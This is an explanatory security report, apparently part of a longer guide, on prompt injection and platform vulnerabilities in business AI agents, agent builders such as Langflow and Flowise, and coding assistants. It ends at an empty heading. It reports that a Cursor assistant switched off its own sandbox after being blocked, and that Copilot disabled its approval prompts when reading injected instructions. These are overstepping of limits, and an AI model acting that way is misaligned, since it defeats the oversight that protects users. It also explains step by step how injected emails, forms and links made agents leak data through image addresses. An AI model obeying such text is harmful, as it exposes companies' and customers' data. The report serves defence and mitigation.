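Zenity's researchers attacked an agent that is more like the pump company's. In October 2024, Microsoft released a video about a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how Zenity built a simplified replica. The replica starts whenever an email reaches a customer service inbox. It looks up the customer's record in Salesforce, finds the responsible employee in a knowledge file and forwards the request by email.

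The researchers first sent emails that made the agent reply with the names of its knowledge sources and tools, which let them write more precise requests. Sharbat (2025), in *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, reports that the agent then emailed them the whole knowledge file, about ten rows, and later dozens of customer records from Salesforce. No employee had to open or approve anything. This happened in Zenity's replica, so it doesn't show that anyone took data from McKinsey.

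Zenity reported the problem in February 2025. Microsoft fixed it in April, rated it critical and paid an $8,000 reward. Zenity's tests suggest that the fix was mainly a filter that recognises injected instructions. Sharbat warns that attackers can find other wordings, and advises makers to specify which addresses can trigger an agent. The pump company could limit its agent to the addresses of its four hundred suppliers, but an attacker who took over a supplier's mailbox could still trigger it.

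Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) is sceptical of security vendors' reports but accepts this one, partly because Microsoft treated it as serious. It also notes that such a theft would be hard to find in the logs, where one email with 500 customer records might sit among many legitimate ones. A company that has found no sign of abuse may therefore have missed it.

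### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. Aim Labs, a security research group, discovered it, and *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how it worked. An outsider sent an employee a long email with sections on many common office topics. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of those topics, Copilot could retrieve the email along with genuine documents. The attacker had worded the instructions in the email as if they were for the human reader, and Microsoft's injection filter let them through.

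The researchers extracted the data through an image that the model added to Copilot's answer. The image's web address contained the stolen information, and the employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved address belonged to a Teams service that fetched content from other sites on request. That service passed the information to the attacker's server.

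Ravia calls this a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to click a link or open the email. The attack still required the employee to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email. To Ravia's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

Copilot was already working with the employee's own permissions, so end-user credentials don't prevent this kind of attack. An outsider's email can still direct an agent to anything the employee can read.

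Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Microsoft completed the patch in May. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft had tried a fix in April and then found further problems. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks and that customers didn't need to do anything. A later case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), also reports no real attacks, but it cites Aim Labs for this, so it adds no independent confirmation.

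The ForcedLeak attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents, used a public web form. Noma Labs, another security research group, discovered it, and *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a forum repost of Noma's account. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature saves the details that visitors enter on a company's website as a sales lead. The form's description field accepts 42,000 characters, so an attacker has plenty of room for instructions.

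Those instructions could sit in the database until an employee asked Agentforce to read the lead and answer the questions in it. In Noma's demonstration, the agent also collected the email addresses of other leads and put them into an image's URL. Salesforce also restricted which sites could supply images, but its list of allowed sites included an expired domain. Noma bought the domain for $5 and could then collect any data sent in the image requests.

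Noma reported ForcedLeak on 28 July 2025. Salesforce took back control of the domain and on 8 September began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents. Salesforce told Infosecurity Magazine, for its article *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, that its patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Neither Noma nor Salesforce reported any real abuse, but Noma advised customers to check existing leads for suspicious text.

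Salesforce's fix checks web addresses against a list of trusted ones, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack, however the email is worded. But the list has to be right. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* notes that administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption, which may tempt busy administrators to approve too much. PromptArmor, a security vendor, advises against broad entries that cover sites where anyone can post content.

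### The 2026 cases

In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed similar weaknesses in Microsoft's Copilot Studio (ShareLeak, CVE-2026-21520) and Salesforce's Agentforce (PipeLeak). CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that attackers could enter instructions in SharePoint forms and public lead forms that made the agents send data to attacker-controlled servers.

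ShareLeak is the more serious example for a company that builds its own agents. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), an attacker needed neither an account nor any action by an employee. STAR Labs rates its severity 7.5 out of 10 and lists it as fixed and not exploited. Capsule reported the flaw in November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026.

Claw Times claims that the patch didn't fully prevent data from leaving, but this is unconfirmed. The site also calls the patch four months old, although Microsoft released it only three months before the disclosure. For PipeLeak, the site quotes Salesforce as saying it had "remediated the specific scenario described". That wording leaves open whether a different injection would still work. Claw Times also reports that Agentforce's email actions now require a person's confirmation by default.

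The security company Varonis found a vulnerability called SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise. The attacker sends an employee a link to Microsoft's own site with instructions in the web address. One click on the link makes Copilot treat the instructions as the employee's search. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that the data again left in the address of an image, this time through Bing's image search, which was on Microsoft's approved list.

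Microsoft had added a safeguard that turned Copilot's output into plain text so that browsers wouldn't load images from it. SoylentNews reports that the safeguard took effect only after Copilot had finished its answer, when the browser had already requested the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in June 2026. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes the work as a research demonstration.

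### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

The software developer Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write and a way to send information out. The attacker uses the text to instruct the model what to take, the agent's permissions let it take the data, and the outbound channel delivers it. These cases all fit that description, although the channels differ.

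| Case | Private data | Attacker's text | Way out | What someone else had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenable's travel agent | Other customers' reservations | Chat messages | The chat reply | Nothing |
| Zenity's replica | Customer records | Email to a shared inbox | The agent's email tool | Nothing |
| EchoLeak | The employee's emails and files | Email to the employee | Image request through Teams | Ask Copilot a related question |
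| ForcedLeak | Sales leads | Public web form | Image request to an expired domain | Ask Agentforce about the lead |
| ShareLeak | Company data the agent can reach | SharePoint form | Transfer to the attacker's server | Nothing |
| SearchLeak | The employee's emails and files | Web link | Image request through Bing | Click the link |

Willison argues that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the three conditions, because a filter that stops 99 per cent of attacks still leaves some for a determined attacker to find. The condition a company removes determines what remains possible.

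An agent without access to private data cannot leak any. Few business agents can do their job without such data, but many could do it with less than they have. PromptArmor describes a Salesforce setting that replaces sensitive values with placeholders before the text reaches the model. At the pump company, limiting the tool to the sender's own invoices would prevent the agent from retrieving the rival's prices. An attacker might still make the agent send a false payment date or an abusive message from the company's address.

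Keeping out untrusted text would stop outsiders from injecting instructions, but the invoice agent has to read outsiders' emails to do its job. Even an agent that reads only internal records may be exposed, since the ForcedLeak text was already in the company's own database when the agent read it. Keeping out outsiders' text also wouldn't solve the problem of maker credentials, which arises even without an injection.

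Willison considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest condition to remove. If an email tool takes the recipient from the supplier's record, the agent can't use it to email strangers. But a genuine supplier can still ask about a rival and receive the rival's data in the reply. Tenable's travel agent had the same problem, since it had to reply to customers to serve them. In both cases, the company has to limit which records the agent can open for each person.

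Closing every outbound channel also doesn't protect records from being changed. To get a free trip, Tenable's researchers needed only a message to the agent and a tool that could write to the price field. In August 2025, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* announced that standard Agentforce actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password would require human confirmation. This can stop an injected change if the person confirming it notices the problem. It wouldn't have helped Tenable's imaginary travel agency if the agent had asked the customer to confirm the new price, because the customer was the attacker.

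## What happens when the agent-building platform itself has a flaw?

The pump company's analyst runs Langflow on a company server, where his invoice agent uses stored keys for the finance system and the model. If Langflow has a serious flaw, an outsider may be able to take those keys without emailing the agent. Careful instructions and confirmation steps don't help at that point, because the attacker controls the program that carries them out.

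### Why attackers look for builders

Langflow runs its users' Python code by design. An attacker who abuses this could reach any data and secrets the server process can access, according to *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component validation*, a bulletin from IBM, which maintains Langflow.

Those secrets are valuable because they give access to the other systems an agent uses, so breaking into one builder can expose several of them. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), Langflow servers hold keys for model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, for Amazon's cloud and for databases. A thief can use a cloud key from another machine and resell access to a model.

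Sysdig adds that data science teams often run these tools outside the usual security review and may install fixes later than an IT department would. It names n8n as another target for the same reasons. Sysdig sells security monitoring and gives no figures for how common such servers are. It points to Langflow's 145,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but people can star a project without installing it. Still, Sysdig's description fits the pump company's server.

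### One feature, three repairs

Attackers were already exploiting a flaw in Langflow by May 2025, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalogue of flaws known to have been used in attacks. The flaw, which has the public identifier CVE-2025-3248, let attackers run code on Langflow servers. Criminals later used it to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that they control remotely.

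The next major case involved Langflow's sharing feature. A maker can publish a flow, Langflow's name for a workflow or agent, so that anyone with the link can try it without an account. When a visitor uses the link, the server should build and run the version that the maker saved. However, the visitor's request could include a different definition of the flow, with new Python code inside its boxes, and the server would run that code without a sandbox. An attacker needed only one request and no password. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), a copy of the advisory published on 17 March 2026, rates the flaw (CVE-2026-33017) 9.3 out of 10.

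Companies that tried to install the fix had trouble finding it. Langflow's release notes listed the fix in version 1.8.2, and two public vulnerability databases repeated this, but the project's own advisory named version 1.9.0. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, tested 1.8.2 for the software company JFrog and found that a published exploit worked against both the Python package and the ready-made container. The maintainers confirmed that 1.9.0 was the correct version but had not released it by 26 March, nine days after the disclosure. Engelberg and Ouzan therefore recommended a development build that had blocked the exploit in their test.

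The problem continued after version 1.9.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-48519* describes public flows that still accepted a visitor's own Python code until version 1.9.2. In July, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13448* (2026) listed a third flaw in the same place, affecting versions up to 1.10.1. By then, Langflow checked public flows against a list of forbidden components to keep them from executing code, but the list left out several components that can run code, including one that analyses spreadsheets.

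A list of forbidden components has to stay complete as developers add new components. It is safer for the server to ignore any definition that a visitor sends and run only the saved flow. A saved flow that contains a code-running component could still be dangerous if strangers can choose its input.

### How soon the attacks came

Sysdig put vulnerable Langflow servers online as honeypots, decoys that record what attackers do. The first attempt to exploit CVE-2026-33017 came about 20 hours after the advisory. Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time and concluded that the attackers had worked from the advisory, which named the vulnerable address and explained how attackers could inject code.

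The early visitors only checked whether the attack worked. Within a few hours, others were reading configuration files and copying environment variables, which often hold a server's passwords and keys. One attacker already had a second program stored on another machine, ready to install on the server.

Sysdig counted six internet addresses in 48 hours. It thinks four belonged to one operator and the other two may have belonged to another, so there may have been only two attackers. The 20 hours are also an upper limit on the time to the first attack, because Sysdig set up its decoys only after the advisory appeared, and somebody may have attacked a real server earlier.

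Other Langflow flaws show a wide range of delays between publication and the first known attack:

- CVE-2026-55255 became public on 23 June 2026, and Sysdig saw an attack two days later.
- CVE-2026-9198 became public on 17 July, when IBM also released a fix. CISA listed it as exploited on 4 August, according to Indusface's *CVE-2026-9198*.
- CVE-2025-34291 received a fix in December 2025. In late May 2026, CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) warned that attackers were using it.
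- CVE-2026-0768 became public on 9 January 2026. GCVE's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026) dates the first known exploitation to 29 August.

The last of these was in the part of Langflow that checks a maker's custom code for errors. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* explains that an outsider could get this checker to run code as root, the account with full control of the machine. A researcher had reported the flaw in July 2025. Within days of the first attack, the security firm VulnCheck recorded more than 360 attempts on its decoys. The attackers were again searching for keys and passwords.

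VulnCheck also says it knew of one exploited Langflow flaw before 2026 and learned of 11 more during 2026. It counted over 15,000 successful attacks using three flaws. SecurityWeek doesn't report how many of these hit real companies rather than decoys, and one automated tool can attack the same server many times. The figures are good evidence that attackers are interested in Langflow, but they don't show how many victims there were.

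A monthly update would be too slow to protect the pump company from a flaw like CVE-2026-33017. Even installing version 1.8.2 on the day it came out would have left the server vulnerable. Keeping the server off the public internet would have protected it from these scans, whichever version it ran. Updates still matter for older flaws, because attackers continue to look for servers that haven't been updated in months.

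### Taking over a server or borrowing someone's flow

CVE-2026-33017 lets an attacker run code on the server, while CVE-2026-55255 lets them run another user's flow. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* explains that Langflow accepted a flow's ID from any logged-in user without checking whether that user was allowed to run it.

The first flaw is worse on the pump company's own server. Anyone who can run code there can already read the stored keys, so borrowing a flow gives them no additional access. The difference between the two flaws matters if a provider hosts Langflow for many customers and runs each customer's code in a separate sandbox.

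Suppose the pump company uses such a service. A rival who signs up as an ordinary customer and exploits the code-execution flaw controls only their own account's sandbox, and would need another flaw to get out of it. With CVE-2026-55255, the rival instead sends the service the ID of the pump company's invoice flow. The service runs that flow in the pump company's sandbox, with the pump company's credentials, and returns the answer to the rival. A working sandbox can't prevent this, because the service itself started the flow for the wrong person. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the rival misuses the platform's authority instead of the maker's.

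Sysdig saw one operator use both flaws against the same server in the same week. The operator concentrated on running code and sent only two requests through the other flaw, with a prompt that asked other people's flows to reveal their API keys. Sysdig inferred from the design how one customer could reach another on a hosted service, but it did not record a theft of that kind.

Requiring a login may also do little to stop an attacker. When Langflow's auto-login option is on, anyone who opens the page becomes a superuser, an administrator with full rights, without entering a password.

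### The October flaws and the fixed versions

*Langflow OSS &lt;=1.12.2*, a listing by the scanning service Pentest-Tools, describes CVE-2026-93674, another flaw that lets attackers run code without logging in. The listing gives a publication date of 7 October 2026. On 18 October, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attempts to exploit a critical Langflow flaw.

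IBM then published a bulletin on 28 October describing two flaws rated 9.8 out of 10. *Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German summary of the bulletin, reports that attackers can exploit both without an account and that both affect versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. One lets an attacker bypass the login checks, and the other lets an attacker run code. IBM offered no workaround. Citing The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), Cornelißen adds that one flaw involves how Langflow lists its MCP tools and the other results from an incomplete fix to the auto-login check. The auto-login option was still on by default in version 1.12.8.

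As of 3 November, Cornelißen knew of no attacks using these two flaws, but Metasploit, a widely used toolkit of ready-made attacks, already had a module for the login bypass. The module lists the server's MCP tools but doesn't run code.

| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Login needed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017 | Run code through a public flow | No | 1.9.0; some databases wrongly gave 1.8.2 |
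| CVE-2026-48519 | Run code through a public flow | No | 1.9.2 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Run another user's flow | Yes | 1.9.1 or 1.9.2; sources disagree |
| CVE-2026-13448 | Run code through a public flow | No | A version after 1.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | Run code through the code checker | No | Not stated; known to affect versions up to 1.4.2 |
| CVE-2026-93674 | Run code | No | A version after 1.12.2 |
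| CVE-2026-93680 | Bypass the login checks | No | 1.13.0 |
| CVE-2026-110186 | Run code | No | 1.13.0 |

For CVE-2026-55255, Help Net Security gives 1.9.2 as the fixed version, while Pentest-Tools' entry, *Langflow &lt; 1.9.1*, implies 1.9.1. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* notes that no source gives a fixed version for CVE-2026-0768. Neither uncertainty should affect a company's choice of version, since every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 has the two critical flaws from IBM's October bulletin. Version 1.13.0, released on 22 October, was the first without them.

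### When a prompt becomes a program

In the Langflow attacks described so far, the attacker sends code directly to the server. In Flowise, an attacker could get the model to write the code instead.

The CSV Agent component in Flowise answers questions about tables of data. The pump company could use it to compare suppliers' price lists. The model writes a short Python program to find the answer, and Flowise runs it. An attacker who can send text to the agent can try to make the model write a harmful program.

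GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) explains that Flowise checked the model's code against a blocklist, a list of forbidden code, before running it, but that harmful programs could get past this check. The code then ran in Pyodide, a version of Python designed mainly for web browsers, with no sandbox to separate it from the server. The attacker could do anything that Flowise's account on the server could do. Zero Day Initiative, which coordinated the disclosure, confirms in *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) that the attacker did not need to log in.

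Blocklists are especially weak for program code because a programmer can write the same operation in many ways. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73486* describes a related flaw in the same component, where a logged-in attacker could disguise forbidden code to get past the blocklist. Flowise 3.1.3 fixed both flaws.

The project had repaired this component before. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-41264* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in which Flowise ran code generated by the model without proper sandboxing, and lists 3.1.0 as the fixed version. The record for that flaw appeared on 23 April 2026, the same day a researcher reported the new flaw, which he had found in version 3.1.1.

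The two advisories on CVE-2026-70477 don't mention any real attacks. GitLab rates the flaw 9.0 and considers it hard to exploit, perhaps because the attacker depends on what the model writes. BugsToday's *Flowise Turns Prompt Injection Into RCE. The CSV Agent Is the Weapon* (2026) cites the Zero Day Initiative, which rates the flaw 9.8 and considers it easy to exploit. The difference matters little to a company that passes outsiders' text to this component, since an attacker can keep trying new wordings.

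This kind of attack can also get around a firewall. Suppose the pump company hides its Flowise server from the internet but has an agent pass suppliers' emails to the CSV Agent. A malicious supplier can't connect to the server, but the company's own mail system delivers the supplier's text to the model. If the model writes the harmful program, the server runs it.

Langflow had a similar problem with the assistant that helps makers build components. Cornelißen lists a flaw from IBM's October bulletin that let someone with a low-privilege account get the assistant to write a component containing operating system commands and submit it.

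### A test of a commercial platform

A company might expect a commercial platform to be safer than an open-source project, because its developers have stricter reviews and more to lose. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests done for IBM Research in 2025 on two commercial agent products, a coding assistant and a platform for designing agents. The design platform is the closer comparison to Langflow and Flowise. The paper doesn't name either product.

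Customers of the design platform could assemble a chatbot from ready-made tools, test it and publish it. They could also give it a Python interpreter, or write custom tools by describing the expected inputs and supplying the Python code to run. The platform's developers had imposed few restrictions because they saw it as a place for experiments and expected customers to add safeguards before using their agents for real work.

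Acting as ordinary customers, the testers asked the model to write a program that would connect the platform's server to a machine they controlled, so that they could send the server commands. The model output a warning that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The custom tool builder was even easier to misuse because its debugging page let customers run a tool directly, without going through the model, which could otherwise have refused the request.

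Running code was a normal feature of this platform, so the main question was what the code could reach. It ran in a container, a package that is meant to separate one program from the rest of a machine. Eykholt and colleagues found several weaknesses in that separation:

- The container could connect to any address on the internet, so an attacker could send data out or receive commands.
- It had few limits on the requests a program could make to the operating system, and it kept access to sensitive resources on the host machine.
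- It contained leftover certificates, the addresses of internal services and other details that could help an attacker go further.
- Files from earlier sessions remained in storage, so one customer might find data that another had left behind.

A customer could use the leftover files to reach someone else's data without exploiting a flaw like CVE-2026-55255. The paper describes this as a risk and doesn't report that the testers read a real customer's files. The testers told the responsible teams about their findings, but the paper doesn't say whether the teams have fixed the problems. Findings from two products from 2025 can't show how common these weaknesses are today.

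The test still gives a buyer useful questions to ask. The pump company can't inspect a hosted platform's containers, but it can ask the provider whether customers' code can reach the open internet, whether storage is erased after each session, and when an outside team last tested both. A provider's assurance that its model refuses dangerous code wouldn't answer any of these questions.

### Running a builder more safely

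The analyst's Langflow server doesn't need to be reachable from the internet. The agent can collect suppliers' emails by connecting to the company's mail server, and staff can open the builder through the company's private network. Sysdig recommends a firewall or a separate login page in front of Langflow. The separate login page would still work if Langflow's own login checks had a flaw. The company should also turn off public flow sharing if it doesn't use it.

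The analyst should replace auto-login with individual accounts and passwords. Cornelißen reports that anyone who uses Langflow without a password must switch the account to password login before updating to 1.13.0. He also advises copying the database, the secret key and the uploaded files first. Deleting and reinstalling Langflow to fix a login problem can destroy the company's flows.

Authentication alone isn't enough, because attackers can exploit some flaws without logging in and can steal a real user's account. Langflow has a setting that disables custom components, but IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* describes a way for logged-in users to bypass it. The company using the platform should therefore assume that someone will eventually run harmful code and limit what that code can reach. Eykholt and colleagues recommend running code under an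 account with few permissions, in a container with no unnecessary tools or secrets, and allowing outbound connections only to approved addresses.

The invoice agent needs to reach the finance system, the mail server and the model provider. If its server can connect only to those three, an attacker can't send stolen keys directly to their own server, as the attackers did on Sysdig's decoys. They might still email the data out through the company's mail server, so the email tool needs its own limits. The company could also watch for unusual behaviour, such as the builder reading password files. Sysdig, which sells a product that does this, recommends it partly because it can reveal an attack that uses an unknown flaw.

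Imported workflows need the same care as downloaded programs. To a maker, a workflow from a colleague or a public collection looks like a diagram, but in Langflow each box can contain Python code. In Flowise, importing a workflow could trigger the flaw CVE-2026-40933, whose patch is disputed. A company can rely less on that patch by having someone who understands code check each file, then opening it first on a separate server that holds no real credentials. A maker in accounts probably can't check the code herself, so she needs to know whom to ask.

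If an attacker may have reached the server, updating it isn't enough, since they may already have copied the keys. Holm Security advises companies with exposed servers to assume an attacker got in and to replace the Langflow administrator key, cloud credentials, keys for AI services and SSH keys, which give remote access to machines. The pump company would also replace the agent's finance and email credentials. It should first cut off the attacker and rebuild or clean the server, or the new keys could be stolen too.

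Encryption may not protect the old credentials. IBM's *Langflow is affected by weaknesses in secret handling and sensitive configuration access* reports that Langflow created encryption keys from short secrets using an ordinary random number generator, which is unsuitable for security. Someone who copied the database might therefore be able to work out its encryption key. The administrators of each connected system have to cancel the old credentials there. Until they do, an attacker can keep signing in to the finance system from another machine, and the records will show the invoice agent's usual account.

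## What does building agents in code expose?

The developer who writes the pump company's invoice agent for Microsoft Foundry has no Langflow server to patch, but her laptop holds much of what an attacker would look for on one. It has a key for the model and test credentials for the finance system, and it can change the repository, the shared store of code from which the company releases the agent. An attacker who takes over the laptop could alter the agent before it is released, and the repository would record the change under her name.

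### What the company gains and takes on

The agent's instructions, tools and permissions are text files in the repository, so the company can track and review changes to them in source control. If a release goes wrong, the developer can return to the previous version.

The developer can also test the agent before each release. One test could call the invoice tool on behalf of one supplier and request another supplier's invoice. The tool is ordinary code, so if it rejects that request once, it should reject it every time. Tests of the model are less conclusive. She can send it fifty emails with injected instructions and count how often it follows them, but an attacker may find a wording she didn't test that works.

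However, nobody outside the company maintains the code she writes. Her tool might take the supplier's number from the model instead of looking it up from the sender's verified address. It would work in every demonstration, but an email could later cause the model to supply a rival's number. Microsoft repairs its own connectors, but this mistake would remain until somebody at the pump company noticed it. Her agent also relies on packages written by outside developers, which attackers may compromise before she installs them.

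Developers often also give an agent a shell, a tool that runs any command the operating system accepts. For *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026), who works at Microsoft, built a simple agent on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that could read and write files, run shell commands, send web requests and start an automated build. He ran four scenarios ten times without a defence and ten times with one, and counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task.

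| Scenario | Defence | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has a shell but needs only to read and write files | A list of permitted tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A file in the repository contains injected instructions | A filter on the text | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The agent's environment contains passwords and keys | Removal of those secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
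| A build script sends secrets out | A policy check on the script | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The text filter was the only defence designed to detect attacks by their wording, and it performed worst. It also added about 54 minutes to the measured running time because the agent kept retrying. The list of permitted tools reduced the number of runs in which the agent completed its task from seven to six.

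Goel chose both the scenarios and the defences, and ten runs is a small sample. An agent that fails 20% of the time has about a 10% chance of getting through ten runs without a failure. But the third scenario's result depends little on the number of runs, because an agent can't leak a key that isn't in its environment. The pump company's developer can apply this by keeping the finance system's credentials out of the environment where her agent runs commands.

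### How a settings file becomes a program

The developer probably writes the invoice agent with a coding assistant, which is itself an agent. The assistant reads and edits the project's files and runs commands on her laptop, usually with her permissions. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined eight such assistants and described earlier security work on them as fragmented and ad hoc.

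Many assistants read some of their settings from files in the project, so everyone who copies the repository gets the same setup. This is convenient for a team, but it also lets anyone who can change the repository configure the assistant on each colleague's machine, and some of those settings specify a command to run.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws of this kind that affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Donenfeld and Vanunu found them for the security company Check Point.

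The first involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, for example to tidy a file after each edit. The researchers added a hook to a project's settings that opened the Calculator program at the start of a session. Claude Code displayed a prompt to confirm that they trusted the folder, which mentioned running files "with your permission". After they agreed, the Calculator opened without another prompt. A real attacker could have run a harmful program the same way. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

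The researchers then tried to avoid the warning altogether. A project can list MCP servers for Claude Code to start, and starting one runs a command on the developer's machine. Another project setting approved those servers in advance, so the command ran before the developer could read the question about trust. *CVE-2025-59536*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), confirms that code could run before the user accepted. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that no MCP server starts until the user has approved it.

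The third flaw exposed an API key. A project setting determined the web address Claude Code used to reach the model, so an attacker could substitute their own. Claude Code sent its first requests, including the developer's key, before she answered the question about trust. That key could also open files her colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace. Anthropic's service blocked direct downloads of these files, but the researchers asked Claude to copy one and then downloaded the copy. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before it contacts any server.

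An attacker could get GitHub Copilot or the code editor Cursor to write the settings file instead of having to supply it. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that Copilot could change files in a project without asking, including its own settings file, where an experimental setting switched off all requests for approval. If Copilot read instructions that an attacker had hidden in source code or on a web page, it would change the setting and then run any commands that followed. Microsoft told the researcher that it was already tracking the problem, and released a fix in August 2025. Customers have to take action to get the fix, according to Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2025-53773 GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*.

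Cursor required approval before the assistant edited an existing settings file, but not before it created one. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), a prompt injection could therefore add an MCP settings file to a project that had none and use it to run code.

| Product | Flaw | What the attacker supplied | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | A hook in the project's settings | 1.0.87 |
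| Claude Code | CVE-2025-59536 | An MCP server and a setting that approved it | 1.0.111 |
| Claude Code | CVE-2026-21852 | A false address for the model | Update of 28 December 2025 |
| GitHub Copilot | CVE-2025-53773 | Text that made Copilot switch off approvals | Update of August 2025 |
| Cursor | CVE-2025-54135 | Text that made the assistant create MCP settings | 1.3.9 |

These flaws are serious by the usual scores. GitLab's copy of the first advisory rates that flaw 8.8 out of 10, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* rates the Copilot flaw 7.8. But in all five cases, the developer had to open a malicious project or let the assistant read malicious text. An attacker couldn't just scan the internet for a developer's laptop, as attackers do for Langflow servers.

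### Whether the trust question protects anyone

Most of the fixes to Claude Code rely on the developer's answer to a prompt asking whether she trusts a project. Researchers have kept finding ways around that prompt. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) explains that Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 accepted a repository's own claim to belong to a folder the developer had already trusted. An attacker who guessed the name of such a folder could run hooks without triggering the prompt. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.84.

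Attackers could also run code through Git, the program that keeps a project's version history. Coding assistants run Git at startup to see what has changed, and Git can run a helper program named in a configuration file in the project folder. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold found eight such flaws in seven assistants. In Claude Code, the helper program ran before the developer had agreed to trust the project.

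OpenAI's Codex had the same weakness. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) rates its severity 7.3 and notes that the helper program ran outside the sandbox. The attack depends on how the project is delivered, because copying a repository with Git in the usual way omits the dangerous configuration file, while a zip file or a folder on a shared drive can include it. The pump company's developer should be more careful with a project that a contractor emails her than with one she copies from GitHub.

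Fixing only the Git setting behind the latest vulnerability report can leave an agent open to attack through other settings. GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) describes an assistant whose developers had already blocked four ways of running a program through Git. They had mentioned a fifth in a code comment but left it open, and GitLab's researchers used it.

Another weakness of a trust prompt is that the developer answers it only once. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI could keep trusting a project after its settings had changed. Suppose the developer approves the invoice agent's repository in March. If an attacker takes over a colleague's account in June and adds a harmful command to the settings, the developer's assistant may run it without asking again. Mindgard recommends tying approval to the content of the settings instead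 of the folder.

Vendors and researchers also disagree about what the prompt to trust a project is for. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) described Forever Security's attacks on the browsers inside five coding tools. In three of them, a developer who clicked on a file in a malicious project could lose SSH keys and cloud credentials. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the developer would already have chosen to trust the project, although Anthropic accepted a report from another company a day later. Codex and Microsoft's editor VS Code still had no fix on 29 October 2026.

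The vendors' position is reasonable up to a point, since a developer who trusts a project will usually run its code soon anyway. But it doesn't excuse flaws that take effect before the developer answers the trust prompt. Forever's Gal Weizman also argues that people can't use an assistant properly on a project they haven't trusted, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". If he is right, the prompt mainly determines who is responsible afterwards.

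Forever's attack on Cursor shows a different problem with approval. A web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the assistant asked the developer for permission to run it. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the assistant switched off the sandbox and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor fixed it on 1 October. Microsoft presented this kind of persistence after a failed call as an advantage when it reported figures for its newer harness.

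Companies can't rely on vulnerability scanners to warn them about these flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, reports that Cursor fixed one such flaw in three days and then closed the bug report as merely informative. If a vendor issues no advisory, a security team has no entry to look up. It is safer to update assistants automatically and to open unfamiliar projects on a separate machine with no real credentials. Donenfeld and Vanunu also advise reviewers to check changes to settings files as strictly as changes to code.

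### IBM's test of an issue assistant

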